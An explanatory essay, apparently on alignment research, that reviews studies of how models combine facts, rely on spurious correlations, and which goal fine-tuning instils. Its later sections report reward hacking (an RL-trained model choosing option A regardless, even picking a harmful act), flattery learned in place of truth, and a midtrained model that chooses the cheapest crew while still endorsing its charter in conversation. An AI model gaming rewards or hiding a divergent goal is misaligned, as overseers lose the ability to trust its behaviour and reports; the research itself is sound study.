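In the last case, the model might learn that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala and then have to name Scala's creator. It knew only about 65% of the second facts when asked about them directly, so 20% is almost a third of what it could have achieved. This case is the clearest evidence that the model combines facts, because no document linked the fictional person to the answer. When both facts are in one document, the model may simply learn to associate Russ with Showing.

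Balesni and colleagues first published this work as *The Two-Hop Curse*, with a subtitle saying that models trained on both facts fail to learn the conclusion. They are more cautious in the revised version, where they warn that artificial experiments can produce failures that don't reflect how developers train frontier models. Web-trained models also fail to combine two facts when they learn both separately in fine-tuning and have to answer immediately. The failure is only partial when one fact comes from pretraining, and it mostly disappears when the model can write out its steps.

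Balesni and colleagues suggest that the source of a fact matters because a network learns "Hay" in two roles, as an answer to a question about Russ and as the starting point for a question about Hay's birthplace. If its internal representations for the two roles differ, the first lookup doesn't produce anything the second can use. Experiments with small networks support this. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025), adding trivial examples that map each middle item to itself was enough to make two-step answers work. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) traces failures to upper layers that have learned to turn the middle item into an output instead of using it in the second step.

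*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) reports the same mismatch in pretrained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that a woman is now a citizen of Japan. The model names Japan when asked for her country, but when asked for her country's head of state, it often names the head of state of her old country. Shi examined the model's representation of "her country" at the layer where the model finishes reading it for the second lookup (here, the head of state). After fine-tuning, this representation was closer to the new country (or other new item) than to the old one in only 38% of the questions, up from 23% before.

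When Shi replaced the representation with the one the model normally forms when it reads the new item's name, and changed nothing else, accuracy in one model rose from 21–28% to about 55%. The second lookup therefore still worked, but its input was wrong. Shi then added a term to the training objective that makes the model store new facts in this form. On the test with one invented fact, this raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 17% to 49%. The ceiling was 67%, the model's accuracy when the question named the middle item directly. Increasing model size alone helped much less. On questions about changed facts, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 30% after ordinary fine-tuning, and a 14-billion-parameter model scored 38%.

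This resembles linear factorization in the toy grids, where "red" has to contribute the same vector whatever the shape. A model learns about Japan or Scala from many different contexts during pretraining, but a few fine-tuning documents about Hay don't make Hay equally reusable. The toy failure depends on how a model learned the parts, so a large pretraining set doesn't prevent it for parts the model learns later from narrow data.

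### Facts that no document states

Models can sometimes work out a fact from evidence spread over many training examples. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and an unnamed one labelled City 50337. No single example identified the city, but the distances together implied that it was Paris. The model could often name the city and answer questions about its country and food, without writing out any reasoning or seeing the distances again.

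In one of the five tasks, the model trained on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, such as 3x + 2. It could often write the function as computer code, invert it or combine it with other functions, although its training had included no examples of any of these. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task used to compare them.

The ability was unreliable. The models never learned to define some functions, and did poorly when the data came from a hidden mixture of two functions. They were much better at predicting more data like their training data than at stating the rule behind it. In a later check of the function task, the correlation between accuracy on unusual inputs and success at defining the function was only about 0.16.

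The missing fact was absent only from the fine-tuning data. GPT-3.5 had already learned a great deal about Paris, so it only had to connect a new label to a familiar city. A commenter on the researchers' post made the same point about the functions, saying that the model could already represent "subtract 176" and fine-tuning attached a new name to it. On this reading, the experiment resembles the two-step questions with one invented fact. Both show that a model can sometimes combine a new link with what it has already learned to reach a conclusion that no text contains.

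### Why ordinary benchmarks are weaker evidence

Most language benchmarks don't control what the model has seen. Chung and Kim (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution*, found that a very crude measure of overlap with the training data predicts their scores. They trained models with 400 million to 3.36 billion parameters on 8.5, 26 or 60 billion tokens from four web datasets, and tested them on ten benchmarks. For each dataset and benchmark, they calculated:

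overlap score = −Σ (word's share of the benchmark) × log(word's share of the training data)

The sum runs over all words, and a lower score means that the benchmark's common words are also common in training. On the eight benchmarks they plotted for the largest model, the dataset with the lowest score always gave the best results. For a 1.33-billion-parameter model tested on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, the results were:

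| Training data | Overlap score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 11.19 | 65.9% |
| DCLM | 11.55 | 63.2% |
| C4 | 11.65 | 54.6% |

Overall dataset quality doesn't fully explain the pattern. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, C4 had the lowest overlap score and gave the highest accuracy. Missing words don't fully explain it either, since each dataset contained about 99.9% of the words in the benchmarks Chung and Kim examined most closely.

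This makes a good benchmark score weak evidence that a model can handle anything new, but it doesn't show that the model had seen the combinations in the questions. The measure ignores word order, so shuffling every word in FineWeb-Edu would leave its overlap score unchanged but make it useless for learning science. Word frequencies probably predict scores because a dataset with the vocabulary of school science also contains a lot of school science. The models were also small by current standards. On MMLU, which has four options per question, the 1.33-billion-parameter model scored between 23% and 26%, about the same as guessing.

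### Proofs that no one had written

Open mathematical problems provide much stronger evidence, because the training data can't contain a proof that nobody has found. According to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, working with internal Claude models. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The web contained more than a century of methods, partial results and failed attempts, but no proof.

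A month earlier, OpenAI had released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63% of the problems and solve special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, which a search can sometimes find by trying many candidates, and most of the rest are general proofs. One proof shows that the function in the Riemann hypothesis has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The paper containing this proof describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible, so even this result came partly from combining known methods.

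Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised one of those parts as a favourite trick of his, which replaces a geometric space with an object from another field, ergodic theory. The trick and two papers that use it appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he said "could not be farther apart", and these uses of the trick were new.

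A problem labeled "open" may already have been solved. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a list of questions posed by Paul Erdős were changed from open to solved in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, although some had been solved years earlier. A model could have found such a solution in its training data. That explanation is implausible for the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians watched closely.

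These results are evidence that large models can handle new combinations, and that some things are still new to a web-trained model. The models needed the parts to be available, and web data supplied many of them, but the proofs depended on joining those parts in ways that were not in the data. A toy experiment in which a small network fails on an unseen combination, such as a red triangle, is therefore poor evidence that a frontier model can't combine familiar ideas.

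### Proofs have a checker

Success in mathematics need not extend to choosing goals, because a mathematician or a program can check a proof without knowing how the model found it. If a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, it has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 independent attempts, and a proof checker such as Lean can identify the correct proof. An agent making 500 independent decisions in unfamiliar circumstances, with a 1% chance of pursuing the wrong goal each time, is just as likely to do so at least once, and the error may go unnoticed.

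Whether a success rate is good therefore depends on the task. OpenAI's model solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, or roughly 9%, which Leech and colleagues call insanely impressive. But an agent that pursued the intended goal in 9% of new situations would be useless or dangerous.

Training signals differ too. If developers reward a model for valid proofs, a method loses reward whenever it produces an invalid one, and the standard for validity stays the same for the next theorem. The reward in CoinRun didn't distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the end of the level. An agent that was better at combining what it knew might have crossed stranger levels more skilfully and still run past the coin.

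A model that is better at understanding new combinations of familiar ideas is more likely to understand what a person wants from an instruction such as "get the coin, wherever it is." It could then do what the person wants, or it could pursue something else and use that understanding to predict what the person would approve of. If both earn the same reward in training, we can't use the model's record of solved theorems to determine which it has learned.

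## Which correlations stay in web data however large it grows?

The CoinRun researchers could move the coin, but nobody designs the web. Whether web data separates two features depends on what people photograph and what they write about it. If two features nearly always appear together on the web, collecting more of the same data may not separate them.

### Gaps that shrink and gaps that stay

A *sampling gap* is a combination that a dataset lacks because its source rarely produces it and the dataset is too small. If two unrelated words would appear together in an average of 0.25 captions in a dataset the size of LAION-400M, they would appear together in an average of 25 in one a hundred times as large, so the larger dataset would almost certainly contain the combination.

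A *structural gap* comes from the source itself. Suppose that people mostly photograph polar bears on snow and brown bears on grass. These counts are invented:

| | Snow, 2,000 pictures | Grass, 2,000 pictures | Snow, 200,000 pictures | Grass, 200,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | 950 | 50 | 95,000 | 5,000 |
| Brown bear | 50 | 950 | 5,000 | 95,000 |

The larger dataset has 5,000 brown bears on snow instead of 50, but 95% of its bears on snow are still polar bears. A hundred times as much data gives a more precise estimate of the same skew, with the standard error falling from about 0.7 percentage points to 0.07.

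Whether the extra exceptions help depends on how clearly a model can detect the bear's shape. Suppose the shape in a blurry picture makes a brown bear three times as likely as a polar bear, while the snow behind it makes a polar bear 19 times as likely as a brown bear. If the two clues are independent for each kind of bear, the odds favour a polar bear by 19 to 3, a probability of 86%. More data from the same source won't change that answer, because it is the best guess for that source. It becomes a frequent mistake only when people use the model somewhere with many brown bears on snow. If the shape in a sharp picture favours a brown bear by 1,000 to 1, the odds are still about 53 to 1 for a brown bear despite the snow. Clearer evidence about shape can therefore reduce the errors even if the correlation doesn't change.

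### What people leave out of captions

Some structural gaps exist because people systematically leave out things that are true or visible when they write, which is called *reporting bias*. For example, someone who posts a photograph from a match will probably mention the game but not the number of spectators. Researchers first studied this bias in text, where "people murder" is a more common phrase than "people breathe". It may also affect stories about AI, since a machine that follows instructions without incident gives a writer little to write about.

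Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, argue that captions leave out four kinds of information that models need for reasoning. They start from the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which speakers give as much information as the listener needs, stay relevant, and avoid obscurity and claims they can't support. People write "a cat and a dog" rather than "a cat left of a dog" because the longer phrase makes the position sound important and doesn't settle whose left it is. Counting six cats takes effort, and few readers care whether there are exactly six. People also have no reason to mention that a picture contains no parrots. A caption for a boy throwing a ball is unlikely to say that the ball will fall, because everyone knows it will.

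To check this, Kamath and colleagues searched training sets for keywords such as "left of", "before", "not" and the numbers from two to ten. They then inspected 100 matches of each kind by hand, because a phrase like "jeans under $25" says nothing about where the jeans are. The table gives their estimates of how often each kind of information really occurs:

| Training data | Spatial relations | Counts | Negation | Time order |
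|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B (web captions) | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| COCO (captions by paid annotators) | 3.7% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5's training data | 4.7% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Molmo's training data | 2.2% | 16.8% | 3.2% | 0.3% |

The word "black" alone occurs in 3.2% of LAION-2B's captions, while phrases like "left of" and "under" occur in 0.1%. That is still about two million of its roughly two billion captions. Kamath and colleagues suggest that CLIP may learn little from these phrases because its training task is to pick the right caption for a picture from a batch, and recognizing the objects, such as a cat and a dog, is usually enough. Ignoring the word "left" therefore barely hurts the model's performance on that task.

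### Four tests, and what scale does to them

The researchers adapted four existing benchmarks. In the spatial test, a model is given an image of two household objects and must choose between "on", "under", "left of" and "right of". The counting test uses images of two to ten objects. In the negation test, the model must pick the one true caption from four of the form "a photo of a cup that is not red". In the time-order test, it must identify whether a picture shows the moments before or after an event. Expert annotators answered every question correctly.

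| | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Time order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25.0% | 11.1% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| CLIP (ViT-H/14) | 26.0% | 60.0% | 13.2% | 59.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13 billion parameters) | 61.7% | 48.9% | 28.4% | 74.5% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6% | 83.8% | 41.3% | 80.5% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 97.6% | 88.2% | 64.7% | 97.0% |

The ten models with open training data scored an average of 54 points below people. The six versions of CLIP were about 64 points behind, and the four models that generate text were about 40 points behind. CLIP did worse than guessing on negation because it ignores the word "not". Three of the four captions name a property the object has, and CLIP tends to choose one of those. CLIP's counting score is probably too high, since the pictures in that test came from LAION.

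Kamath and colleagues then compared 32 CLIP models of different sizes, trained on between 80 million and 2 billion captioned images. More computation didn't improve spatial reasoning or time order. It helped very slightly with negation, where the error stayed near 87%. It also helped with counting, though matching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computation. These trends are weak evidence about much larger models, because nobody can tell from a score near chance when it might start to rise, and the researchers acknowledge that scaling trends can break. In LLaVA-1.5, nearly doubling the number of parameters raised the spatial score from 37.6% to 61.7%, but other skills didn't improve comparably.

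A CLIP model trained with translated captions from other languages did worse on three of the tests and stayed below chance on negation. Kamath and colleagues conclude that speakers of all languages, not just English, leave these things out. This is weak evidence for such a broad claim, because a shared omission would explain similar scores but not the 20-point drop in counting. Something else about the training probably differed too.

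The commercial models they tested, all from 2024, did much better. Several scored above 90% on spatial relations, and the best counted correctly 92.3% of the time, but none exceeded 65% on negation. Their developers haven't disclosed the training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from data collected for these tasks. Model size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2-VL, with 7 billion parameters, reached 98.3% on the spatial test.

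### Polar bears on grass

Backgrounds are another kind of structural problem, since polar bears spend more time on snow than on grass. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test called CounterAnimal from about 13,000 wildlife photographs of 45 kinds of animal. For each animal, they compared a background where CLIP did well with another plausible background where it did badly. One CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. For vultures, accuracy was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees.

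The researchers chose the backgrounds by looking at that model's errors, so a large drop for it was guaranteed. The comparison between other models is more informative:

| Change | Drop before | Drop after |
|---|---|---|
| Five times as much LAION data, ViT-B/16 | 20.9 points | 20.0 points |
| Five times as much LAION data, ViT-L/14 | 17.6 points | 16.0 points |
| Larger model, ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14, on LAION-2B | 20.0 points | 10.6 points |
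| Filtered data instead of LAION-2B, ViT-L/14 | 16.0 points | 9.4 points |

These results roughly match the bear calculation's prediction. More data from the same source left the drop almost unchanged, while larger models, which presumably detect the animal more clearly, nearly halved it. Models trained on the filtered dataset, DataComp-1B, did far better than those trained on LAION-2B, even though DataComp-1B is smaller.

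Wang and colleagues also prove that a simplified, linear version of CLIP can keep relying on backgrounds however many pictures it trains on. The proof assumes that backgrounds almost always match the label and give a stronger signal than the object. Under those conditions, the model misclassifies at least about half of the pictures whose background matches the other label, however large the dataset is. Real web data contains more exceptions than the theorem allows, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

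Researchers disagree about how much of CounterAnimal's drop comes from backgrounds. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) masked groups of image patches to find the ones behind each of CLIP's predictions. They attributed 6.2% of its errors on the easier photographs and 7.3% on the harder ones to the background. Given the overall error rates of 32.1% and 46.6%, background errors would explain only about 1.4 of the 14.5 percentage points between the two sets. In most mistakes, CLIP confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. The method may undercount background errors, because a background could decide the choice between two similar cats even when the model relies mainly on the animal. But *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) also suggests that backgrounds explain little of the drop, since for two strong CLIP models the gap hardly changed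 when the object was isolated from its surroundings.

Controlled tests avoid this ambiguity by changing the background behind the same object. Agarwal and colleagues used an image editor to place 33 kinds of object in 20 settings each. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, although editing flaws may account for some of that. The drop was close to zero for some objects and more than 50 points for others. When they made the object smaller, the share of errors they traced to the background roughly doubled in most models, as one would expect if models rely more on context when the object is harder to recognize.

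Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) ran the most recent and cleanest test in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasting cut-out objects onto backgrounds that ranged from typical to highly unsuitable. In all 35 vision models they tested, including CLIP, accuracy fell as the background became less related to the object, with a total drop of 9 to 19 points. Pasting can't explain the drop, because the objects were pasted at both ends of the range. When the object was removed, six representative models still picked its label from 1,000 options 13.3% of the time, using only the scene. The trend did not hold for every background, and some scenes with human surroundings made unrelated objects easier to recognise.

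Part of the problem is how models use the information in an image. Bersch and colleagues found that one network gave many wrong answers even when individual patches of the image pointed to the right object. Re-ranking the candidate answers by this evidence recovered up to 5.7 points.

### Rare scenes and current models

Multimodal language models also learn from text what usually happens. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, tested 24 of them on 4,500 questions about unusual but possible scenes. In one picture, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum whose correct answer is 114. When asked what he wrote, most models answer 114. The researchers first asked each question without the picture and excluded those the model happened to get right. They then added the picture and counted how often the model kept its original answer.

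| Model | Correct with the picture | Kept its original answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.9% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.0% | 28.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.9% | 30.4% |

Each question has four options, so a random error would match the original answer a third of the time. Almost nine in ten of these three models' errors matched it, which means that nearly all their mistakes consist of giving the expected answer.

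Ma and colleagues write that scale does not solve the problem, and it clearly hasn't eliminated it, but their results suggest that it helps. In every family of open models, the largest one kept its original answer less often than the smallest. For InternVL3.5, the rate fell from 51.5% with 2 billion parameters to 30.0% with 38 billion. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the rate from 42.7% to 47.7% in the one model where they tested it, whereas Alzahrani and colleagues had found that reasoning helped slightly with altered animals.

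### Filling the gaps on purpose

Developers don't have to take captions as they find them. Kamath and colleagues asked paid annotators to describe 100 COCO photographs under four sets of instructions. The table shows how many captions contained each kind of information:

| Instructions | Spatial relations | Counts | Negation | Time order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO's | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5's | 17 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
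| Those for PixMo, part of Molmo's training data | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| New ones that request all four | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

So people can supply the missing information when asked. But asking for counts and positions did little to increase mentions of time order. Requiring captions of at least 50 words made spatial relations and counts about twice as common, but negation and time order never appeared.

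Training on such information also helps. Kamath and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on about 26,000 examples. When 39% of them involved counting, the model scored 54.4% on the counting test, compared with 50.7% when only 6.9% did, a difference of about 19 questions out of 507. The counting examples came from an existing dataset, so the experiment tests the value of counting data, not of the new instructions, and it shows that more counting examples help when the total amount of data stays the same. Anyone who gives this reply concedes that scale alone is not enough, because someone has to notice what data is missing and pay for it.

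Colours are a better argument for leaving web data as it is. People write "green banana" more often than "yellow banana", because they rarely mention a colour that readers would expect, yet models handle banana colours well. Kamath and colleagues explain that black looks much the same on shoes and on a horse, so a model can learn it from one and apply it to the other. "Before a game" and "before an exam", by contrast, look nothing alike. Reporting bias therefore does little harm where the parts combine in a regular way, as in the additive grids of the toy experiments. Models succeed in such cases because they can handle a combination that the data underrepresents, so the example counts against the claim that web data covers everything. Regularity isn't always enough, however, since CLIP fails to learn "left of" even though it means much the same for a cup as for a bowl.

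Developers now also use other models to generate training data, which can inherit the same bias. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA-1.5's training text, with instructions to include counts and positions. Words for counts were more common in this text than in COCO, but correct counts were rarer because GPT-4 often got them wrong. Newer generators make fewer such errors, but their output still depends on what people think to request.

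Some evidence suggests that developers don't need to find every correlation themselves. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 misleading correlations from GPT-4o's mistakes on ordinary picture questions. For example, it took an umbrella as a sign of rain when the sun was visibly out. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on synthetic pictures of some of these correlations, and its accuracy on real pictures of others rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. The held-out set contained only about 25 correlations, but the size of the gain suggests that the model learned something general about checking the rest of the scene.

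The model's overall performance fell by 14%, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that models get part of their ordinary accuracy from shortcuts. For example, a model that stops treating snow as evidence of a polar bear will do better on brown bears in winter but worse on blurry photographs of polar bears in the Arctic.

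## Does broad pretraining decide which feature a fine-tuned model follows?

Even if web data separated every pair of features, developers would still train the model further on much narrower data. Pretraining may include all combinations of two features, while post-training rewards the model only on examples where the two agree. Those rewards are equally consistent with following either feature.

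### Four combinations, two with a reward signal

Suppose that developers want a model to give true answers, and that their raters judge only questions whose answers they know. In post-training, every true answer then matches what the rater believes, and every false answer contradicts it:

| | Matches the rater's belief | Contradicts the rater's belief |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | Earns reward | Never comes up |
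| False answer | Never comes up | Loses reward |

Web text contains both true and false statements that agree or disagree with what the audience believes. For example, textbooks correct popular myths, and flatterers agree with their boss's mistakes. The model has therefore probably learned to represent both truth and agreement. But saying what is true and saying what the rater believes earn exactly the same reward in post-training, and they lead to opposite answers when the rater is wrong.

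A simple model shows what happens next. Let the score of an answer be a × truth + b × agreement, where each feature is +1 or −1. The two features are always equal in post-training, so gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount. Suppose it adds 2 to each:

| | Model that starts out favouring truth | Model that starts out favouring agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Weights after pretraining (truth, agreement) | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |
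| Weights after post-training | 5, 3 | 3, 5 |
| Score of a true answer that the rater believes | 8 | 8 |
| Score of a true answer that the rater doesn't believe | 2 | −2 |

The two models behave identically throughout post-training, but afterwards the one that favours agreement rejects true answers whenever the rater is mistaken. Pretraining therefore decides which behaviour the developers get, depending on which feature it gave the larger weight. Full coverage in pretraining doesn't guarantee the behaviour they want, because web text contains flattery as well as textbooks, and the model learns to predict both.

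A few examples in which the rater is mistaken would change this. Rewarding a true answer that the rater disagrees with raises the weight on truth and lowers the weight on agreement. If training continues until the weights settle, the difference between the two weights depends on these examples and no longer on pretraining. In this simple model, the share of such examples affects only how long the weights take to settle.

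### Biases that survive pretraining

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, prove a general version of this result for linear classifiers:

final weights = part set by the fine-tuning data + part of the starting weights that the data never affects

In the example, the truthful model's final weights of (5, 3) are the sum of (4, 4), which post-training sets, and (1, −1), which remains from pretraining. Cohen-Wang and colleagues conclude from the theorem, as a rule of thumb, that pretraining can help with inputs unlike anything in the fine-tuning data but doesn't correct biases within that data.

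One study tested this on image classifiers. For a baseline, the researchers took 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet and plotted each model's accuracy on the ordinary test against its accuracy on an altered one. They then took 55 models that had broader pretraining before fine-tuning on ImageNet, and measured how far each one's accuracy on the altered test exceeded the baseline for models with the same ordinary accuracy. The largest of these 55 had a billion parameters and had trained on 2 billion captioned images.

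Some of the pretrained models did much better than the baseline on sketches. On the re-collected ImageNet test, which closely resembles the original, none beat the baseline by more than 1.80 percentage points. Fang and colleagues found CLIP more robust on this test, but they tested it without fine-tuning on ImageNet. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that models are often more robust before full fine-tuning than after, though usually less accurate on the original task.

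Controlled changes to ImageNet gave the same pattern. In one experiment, half of the training pictures had a colour tint specific to their class and the rest had a random tint, while every test picture had a random tint. Pretraining gave almost no protection against the misleading class tints. It helped substantially when the training pictures had no tint, or when the test pictures were upside down. Contrary to this pattern, pretraining helped somewhat when 90% of the training pictures had the misleading tint, perhaps because it let the models learn more from the few that didn't.

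A test with faces shows how developers can use this. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model can use gender as a shortcut for hair colour. Fine-tuning CLIP on CelebA gave a model hardly more robust than one trained from scratch. Cohen-Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP on just 64 pictures: 32 photographs of women and 32 copies edited to show the other hair colour. This model was more robust than the one fine-tuned on all of CelebA. It also worked better on men than models trained from scratch on the same kind of data, even though the 64 pictures included no men.

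In this experiment, the model got its breadth from pretraining, and the small dataset determined which feature it followed. This supports part of the argument from web-scale data, because a developer who knows about a shortcut may need only a few dozen well-chosen examples to remove it. But the bias in CelebA persisted even though blond men appear in the fine-tuning data and presumably in CLIP's web data too.

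### When more pretraining favours the better feature

An older experiment with language models seems to contradict this rule. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned models to sort sentences into two classes, using examples where either of two features predicted the class. One feature was grammatical, such as whether the main verb ends in "ing", and the other was superficial, such as whether the sentence contains "the". They then tested the models on sentences where the two features predicted different classes.

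"Learning Which Features Matter" (2020) paired each of four grammatical features with each of five surface features to make 20 tasks. It compared 12 new versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, each pretrained on between 1 million and 1 billion words, with the public version, pretrained on about 30 billion. Separate tests with unambiguous examples showed that most of the models could learn either kind of rule, so a model that followed the surface rule was usually able to learn the grammatical one too.

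Only the public version showed any regular preference for grammar when all the examples were ambiguous, and it still followed the surface rule much of the time. Warstadt and colleagues also replaced a few of the 10,000 training examples with ones that fitted only the grammatical rule:

| Words in pretraining | Examples needed before models began to favour grammar |
|---|---|
| 1 million | The switch was still incomplete at 100 |
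| 10 million or 100 million | 30 to 100 |
| 1 billion | 10 to 30 |
| About 30 billion | Often none |

More pretraining therefore made the models more likely to follow the intended rule and reduced the evidence they needed to do so. The size of the effect depended on the features. Most models ignored sentence length even without this evidence, but they had a strong bias towards rules about capital letters.

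These results fit the theorem better than they fit the rule of thumb. Warstadt and colleagues' ambiguous examples fill only two of the four cells, so the fine-tuning data doesn't determine what the model does in the other two, but the starting weights can. CelebA fills all four cells unevenly, and a model that fits it closely learns the uneven pattern. Pretraining matters most where the fine-tuning data provides no evidence, as when two goals always earn the same reward.

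Predicting text constantly requires grammar and only occasionally requires counting words, so it makes sense that more pretraining text strengthens grammatical features. It's much less clear that pretraining also favours an intended goal, such as telling the truth rather than agreeing with someone, since people often write to do either.

Thirty billion words is also a small training set today, and later work shows that the amount of data isn't the only thing that matters. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports results on the same tasks for models trained on small amounts of text in a 2023 competition. Most of them still favoured surface features, but one with a modified architecture sometimes favoured grammar significantly more than Llama 2, a far larger model.

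### Making good answers likely enough

Pretraining clearly makes post-training more effective, and *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why. It measures coverage by the proportion of answers in the data to which the model gives at most 1/N of their probability in the data, so a lower value is better. This is different from the share of combinations that appear in the training data. The paper proves that drawing about N answers and keeping the one with the highest reward works well if and only if this value is low. A model that only occasionally gives a good answer, such as a correct proof, will produce one if it tries often enough, but if it practically never gives one, there is nothing to reward. The paper also proves that learning to predict text can improve this measure faster than it improves the average prediction error.

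The theory explains how a model comes to produce answers that earn reward, but not which goal leads the model to give them. A truthful model and an agreeable one give the same answers to questions whose answers the raters know, so they have the same coverage on those questions and earn the same reward. Sampling a thousand answers instead of ten wouldn't distinguish the two models, because they differ only on questions that post-training leaves out.

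### Always option A

Reinforcement learning can favour a shortcut even when the pretraining data contradicts it. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models on 1,266 of them, always putting the right answer at option A. Every reward was correct, but a model received the same reward whether it solved the problem or simply chose A. Web text surely contains many questions whose answer is B, C or D.

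When Mishra and colleagues shuffled the options in a test of 135 new questions, Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, and it chose A 94% of the time. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems. This may be partly because a model that already solves nearly everything gains little extra reward from the shortcut, but the researchers conclude that size alone doesn't determine which models are susceptible. The training also began with single-letter answers, which probably made the shortcut easier to find.

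Some models could still do the mathematics. On 66% of the test questions, Qwen2.5-3B wrote reasoning that supported the right answer and then chose the wrong option, according to a language-model judge. A stricter check, which looked only at the last number in the reasoning, found this on 19%. Like the CoinRun agent, the model was still competent, but it chose according to the feature that had always come with the reward.

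The habit of choosing A also spread to unrelated questions. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A for 77% of 50 questions on subjects such as biology and logic, compared with 27% after training with shuffled options. On one prompt that offered a harmful act and honest work, the model chose the harmful act 84% of the time when it was option A and never when it was option B. Further training on shuffled mathematics problems removed the habit in some models, but two of the three runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A for about 84% of the unrelated questions. Training examples that separate two features in one subject may therefore not separate them in other subjects.

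Less extreme correlations have less predictable effects. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three post-training methods on data where a misleading feature was present at a rate of 10% or 90%. The higher rate often, but not always, made models worse, and no method was best on every task.

### The charter and the cheapest crew

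*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the four-cell argument in large language models. Midtraining trains a model on added documents between pretraining and post-training. Here, the documents describe an invented world where AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. Some models were trained on documents in which clerks follow a charter and choose crews by skill and how recently they have worked. The charter never mentions cost. Other models were trained on documents in which clerks choose the cheapest crew.

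All the models then trained on the same 8,192 examples, in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, followed the motive from its documents when the two choices differed:

| Motive in the documents | All 8,192 examples fit both motives | 164 examples favour the other motive |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the charter | 90% | 13% |
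| Choose the cheapest crew | 92% | 46% |

The middle column matches the simple model of truth and agreement. With identical, ambiguous fine-tuning, each model kept the preference it started with. In the last column, 164 examples were enough to override that preference, although the documents contained 190 million tokens. Those examples made up only 2% of the fine-tuning data, coincidentally the same share that made a difference in CoinRun. A few distinguishing examples can therefore correct or corrupt a model's goal, depending on which motive they favour.

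After the 164 examples, the charter-trained model usually chose the cheapest crew, but this change didn't show up in ordinary conversation. Its answers described the charter correctly and endorsed it about as often as they did without those examples.

The post-training method also mattered. In a version of Gemma 4, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34% after the model imitated ambiguous examples, but by only 8% after reinforcement learning on ambiguous tasks without written reasoning. After reinforcement learning, models with and without the documents both preferred the cheapest crew, which may have been easier to learn because comparing prices is simpler than applying a set of rules. When the models could reason in writing, the one trained on the charter sometimes quoted it and still chose the cheapest crew.

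Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents could fill gaps in the demonstrations. They fine-tuned models on examples that followed the charter but used only five of its seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two clauses 53% of the time if it had been trained on documents about the charter and 19% if it hadn't. The documents helped, but much less reliably than demonstrations did. Most of these experiments used a single training run per condition, and the shipping task is far simpler than real work.

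OpenAI's midtraining experiment, which used documents about well- or badly-behaved AI, fits the simple model less well. The later training covered mathematics, coding and reasoning tasks, with no safety training. Those tasks have little bearing on good conduct, so the simple model would predict that the difference between the two midtrained models persists. It did persist on questions close to the documents, but the models showed no consistent difference in chat and no significant average difference as agents. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model midtrained on documents about badly-behaved AI did better.

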